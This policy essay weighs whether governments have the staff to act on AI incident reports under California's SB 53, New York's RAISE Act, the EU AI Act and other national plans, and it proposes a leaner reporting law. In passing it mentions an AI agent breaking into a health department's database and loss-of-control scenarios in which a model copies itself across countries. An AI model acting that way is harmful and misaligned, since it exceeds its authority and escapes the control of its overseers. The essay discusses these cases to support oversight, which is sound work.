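New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting deadline of three days, compared with California's 15. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a new office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The act applies only from January 2027, so the office has no record to examine yet. Unlike an emergency agency, the department already charges the companies it regulates for the cost of supervising them, but it has much less experience with emergencies.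 Illinois has also enacted a law with reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A shorter reporting deadline moves work from the company to the agency that receives the report. A developer may know what its model did after 15 days, but after three it will often know only that something went wrong. The agency then has to ask more questions, decide with less information whom to warn, and correct the warning later. The shorter deadline is probably still better when a break-in is under way, provided the agency has somebody to make the calls.

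Article 73 of the EU's AI Act places the heaviest demands on the agencies that receive incident reports. Companies report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products are safe and legal. An authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include taking a product off the market. To do that well, it would need to establish whether the AI system caused the harm, which other customers use it and whether withdrawing it would also cause harm.

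The EU's AI Act requires member states to give the national authorities that enforce it enough money and skilled staff, and to report on those resources to the European Commission every two years. States had until August 2025 to name the authorities, and many were late.

Mengesha and colleagues give the reporting duty's start date as August 2, 2026, as in the original act, but when it will start in practice is less clear. The duty covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems. Wherever the rules are postponed, authorities will receive few reports until the rules take effect.

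Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to report early, when they know least about the incident and their legal risk is greatest.

### National plans

The US AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, creates no reporting duty. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry so that incident response teams' standards and equipment cover AI, and that CISA add AI to the playbooks federal agencies follow after a cyber incident. It also proposes a center led by the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information about AI security threats.

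These tasks are sensible for agencies with staff to spare, but CISA has lost about a third of its employees, and the federal government has withdrawn its funding from the two centers that serve states and election offices. A new center would help a county only if the county could join and had someone to read the warnings. The plan includes no budget for this work and no deadlines by which to judge it.

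China's approach to AI emergencies starts from its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, rescue, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on a list for monitoring alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

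An official who already handles floods and epidemics under the same four phases would not have to learn a new structure for AI. However, the guidelines are mainly for companies that provide AI services, and advise them to monitor continuously and act quickly. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's measures so far mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes, and that emergency preparation remains underdeveloped. The policies they recommend focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Local agencies are mostly responsible for emergency response, and the study does not examine how many staff Chinese cities or counties have for it.

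Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks. Such arrangements were less common for responding to incidents and recovering afterwards (around 40%), notifying other countries and holding joint exercises (fewer than 30%), and reporting incidents and near misses (about a quarter). The 13 high-income countries scored better overall.

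In this sample, more countries have published plans for responding than for receiving reports. Most of the countries lacked stable response arrangements, even though the scores count published plans whether or not anyone has staffed them.

### Whether reporting needs a capable state

Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws assume the state can trace an incident to its source, contain it and repair the damage, but that no law specifies how. They see the same omission in companies' safety policies. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to take certain precautions if its model develops a dangerous ability, but the promise commits only that developer. Companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders cannot compare them, and Anthropic now makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. Only a government could check every company and compel a response.

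This argument overstates what California's law requires. OES must review reports and may forward them, but nothing in the section obliges it to trace, contain or repair anything. Legislators did expect more. A California Assembly analysis describes the reporting system as a way to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", but the law makes OES responsible only for tracking them and makes no one responsible for addressing them. Article 73 fits the argument much better, because its recipients have a week to act.

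Mengesha and colleagues also argue, based on the loss-of-control scenarios in their pilot, that partial capability may be no better than none. That is a fair warning about a model that is copying itself across several countries. But most incidents so far have been much simpler, and a quick phone call to the owner of a compromised system helps a lot even if the caller can do nothing else.

### What companies can contain

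The state may not have to contain an AI system if the company that runs it can. A developer can stop its own AI agents or close a criminal's account faster than an agency could get a court order. It also has the logs and the engineers. For incidents on a company's own service, this largely answers the concern raised by Mengesha and colleagues.

Stopping a model does not repair the damage it has already done. Once an AI agent has broken into a health department's database, only the department or its contractor can close the gap, change the passwords and work out which records were exposed. SB 53's reporting section does not require the developer to tell the department about the breach. A company also cannot switch off a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

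Someone also has to check what the company reports, since OpenAI's first notice to Services Australia did not mention the access to credentials that OpenAI later admitted.

In November, California's advisers recommended legally requiring companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would demand much more of officials than reviewing reports. Before ordering a shutdown, they would have to know within hours whether the danger was real, whether the protocol would work, and which hospitals or dispatch centers relied on the model.

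The state's record with complicated technology is a reason for caution. OES expected to finish a new 911 network by 2022 for $132 million over five years. California has since spent $456.6 million on it, and the completion date is now 2030. OES paused the changeover in late 2024, after reports of outages and of lost or misrouted calls at the first 23 call centers to start switching. Ordering a shutdown is a different task, but it also requires officials to direct private suppliers whose systems they only partly understand.

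### Reports as records

Reports can also be useful when nobody responds to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way out of the dilemma between regulating too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people unprotected. Collecting evidence now should improve later rules. A recipient with two employees could do this, since the work is mostly reading reports, comparing them and asking companies for missing details.

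This is the best defense of California's law as written, and experience in other fields supports it. International aviation rules call for investigating near misses without assigning blame, so regulators can learn from them before a crash. The people who write security standards could learn in the same way from a few well-described AI incidents a year.

The defense is weaker for local agencies. They need to know which weakness an agent used and whether they have it too, and an anonymized summary that arrives up to a year later is unlikely to tell them in time. The narrow definition of an incident also limits the evidence, because it leaves out near misses, which would provide most of the lessons. Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort incident reports as a choice that California still has to make. If the state sorts them only for researchers and legislators, they will not reach the offices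 that could use them.

### Whether duties bring staff

New duties can lead agencies to build the capacity those duties seem to assume. SB 53 led to the proposal for ten new posts across OES and the Department of Justice, and Michael Chen, who helped to write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford, now works at OES. In September, two years after vetoing tougher legislation, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules for AI (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also told them to speed up the implementation of two new laws that set up independent organizations to assess AI models and a state registry of AI auditors. The state could then rely on outside specialists for some of the checking, but it would still need people who could tell a good assessment from a bad one.

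Some of the new capacity should reach local offices. In August, the Governor of California (2026) described a program that uses AI to help state agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators detect and respond to cyberattacks. OES now also offers California's public bodies free membership in MS-ISAC, the information sharing center that began charging when federal funding ended. Both measures came from the state's cybersecurity work, and SB 53 required neither. This suggests that a reporting duty brings staff to the office named in the law and seldom to others.

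Even that office was given its duty before it had the staff to carry it out. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in March the legislature was still considering whether to pay for the two posts.

### Seventeen risk assessments in 90 days

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave nine departments and agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI to the industries they oversee, such as water, energy and health care. They submitted 17 assessments, as required. In December 2024, GAO compared them with six basic steps of a risk assessment.

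| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Explained the method | 15 |
| Identified uses of AI in the industry | 17 |
| Identified the risks, including how likely they were | 0 |
| Evaluated the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identified ways to reduce risks | 16 |
| Matched those measures to particular risks | 0 |

The agencies completed the descriptive steps but none of the steps that required judgment. Sixteen listed useful precautions, but without a ranking of the risks, a water utility could not have known which to pay for first.

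The agencies missed steps partly because they lacked time and partly because the template from the Department of Homeland Security left those steps out, so many agencies had followed the instructions. Officials also said that AI was changing quickly and that they had little data on past incidents. More time would not have solved everything, since a new template seven months after the deadline still did not fully cover how likely a risk was. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably estimate such likelihoods for AI.

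GAO did not measure how many people worked on the assessments, so its review cannot distinguish a staff shortage from a badly designed task. It does show that meeting a deadline is poor evidence of capacity, even for national departments with specialists and legal support. If a state required an AI risk assessment within 90 days, a county with one emergency manager could also produce one, probably by copying a template, and the state would learn very little from it.

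President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due, so agencies that had learned from the first round lost the chance to apply those lessons.

### A law for the staff agencies have

A reporting law that suited agencies' present capacity would begin with one telephone number, answered day and night by an existing emergency center. Companies would still file details through a portal, but a person would hear about anything urgent within minutes. The law would name the agency in charge of each kind of incident, so the person answering the phone would know whom to contact. Mengesha and colleagues cite research that found officials built their networks of contacts during, rather than before, the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19.

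Developers would also have to notify the affected organization directly, explaining in plain language what the AI system had accessed, which passwords to change and whom to call at the company for help. A small town could give that notice to its website contractor and ask for a repair, without employing anyone who understood AI. OES could add these items to its own form now, since SB 53 sets out what the form must include and does not forbid additions.

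Some events would be reportable before they caused harm. The short list from Gomez and colleagues is a reasonable start, though for local purposes it should also include unauthorized access by an AI agent to any government system. A broader definition would bring in more reports, so the agency would need a simple rule for sorting them. The agency could call the affected office at once if an intruder might still be inside, warn other offices within a few days if they used the same software, and keep everything else for the yearly summary. The law would have to let the agency share warnings with cities, counties and tribes, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

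Legislators drafting a bill could estimate the hours it would require from every office that has to act on it. If a state or federal law required each of the 7,164 local emergency management agencies on Argonne's list to spend two hours a month on AI incident paperwork, the total would be about 172,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 83 full-time jobs. A legislature that saw that figure might prefer to have one analyst in each state do the paperwork once.

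For the same reason, the law would leave out some popular requirements. Local offices would not have to decide whether AI played a part in an incident, because they usually cannot know and the answer seldom changes what they should do first. They would also not have to write separate AI plans. Each could instead add a page to its existing plan with the emergency number and the names of people authorized to disconnect a system.

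Both the company and the recipient of its report would have deadlines. California could test its response times cheaply by sending a practice report through its portal once a month, at an unexpected hour, and recording how long staff took to read it and call the right county. If a practice report sat unread over a weekend, as a real one nearly did in Australia, the state would know that a shorter deadline for companies would not yet help.

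Stronger powers would take effect only once the state had the staff to use them. A state could immediately require companies to have shutdown protocols, because companies would do most of that work. Its own power to order a shutdown could start after it had hired the staff, listed the public services that depend on each major model or data center, and practiced the decision with the local agencies that would lose those services. An emergency might happen before then, so the law would also need a temporary arrangement, such as a contract with outside specialists and a named official who could act on their advice.
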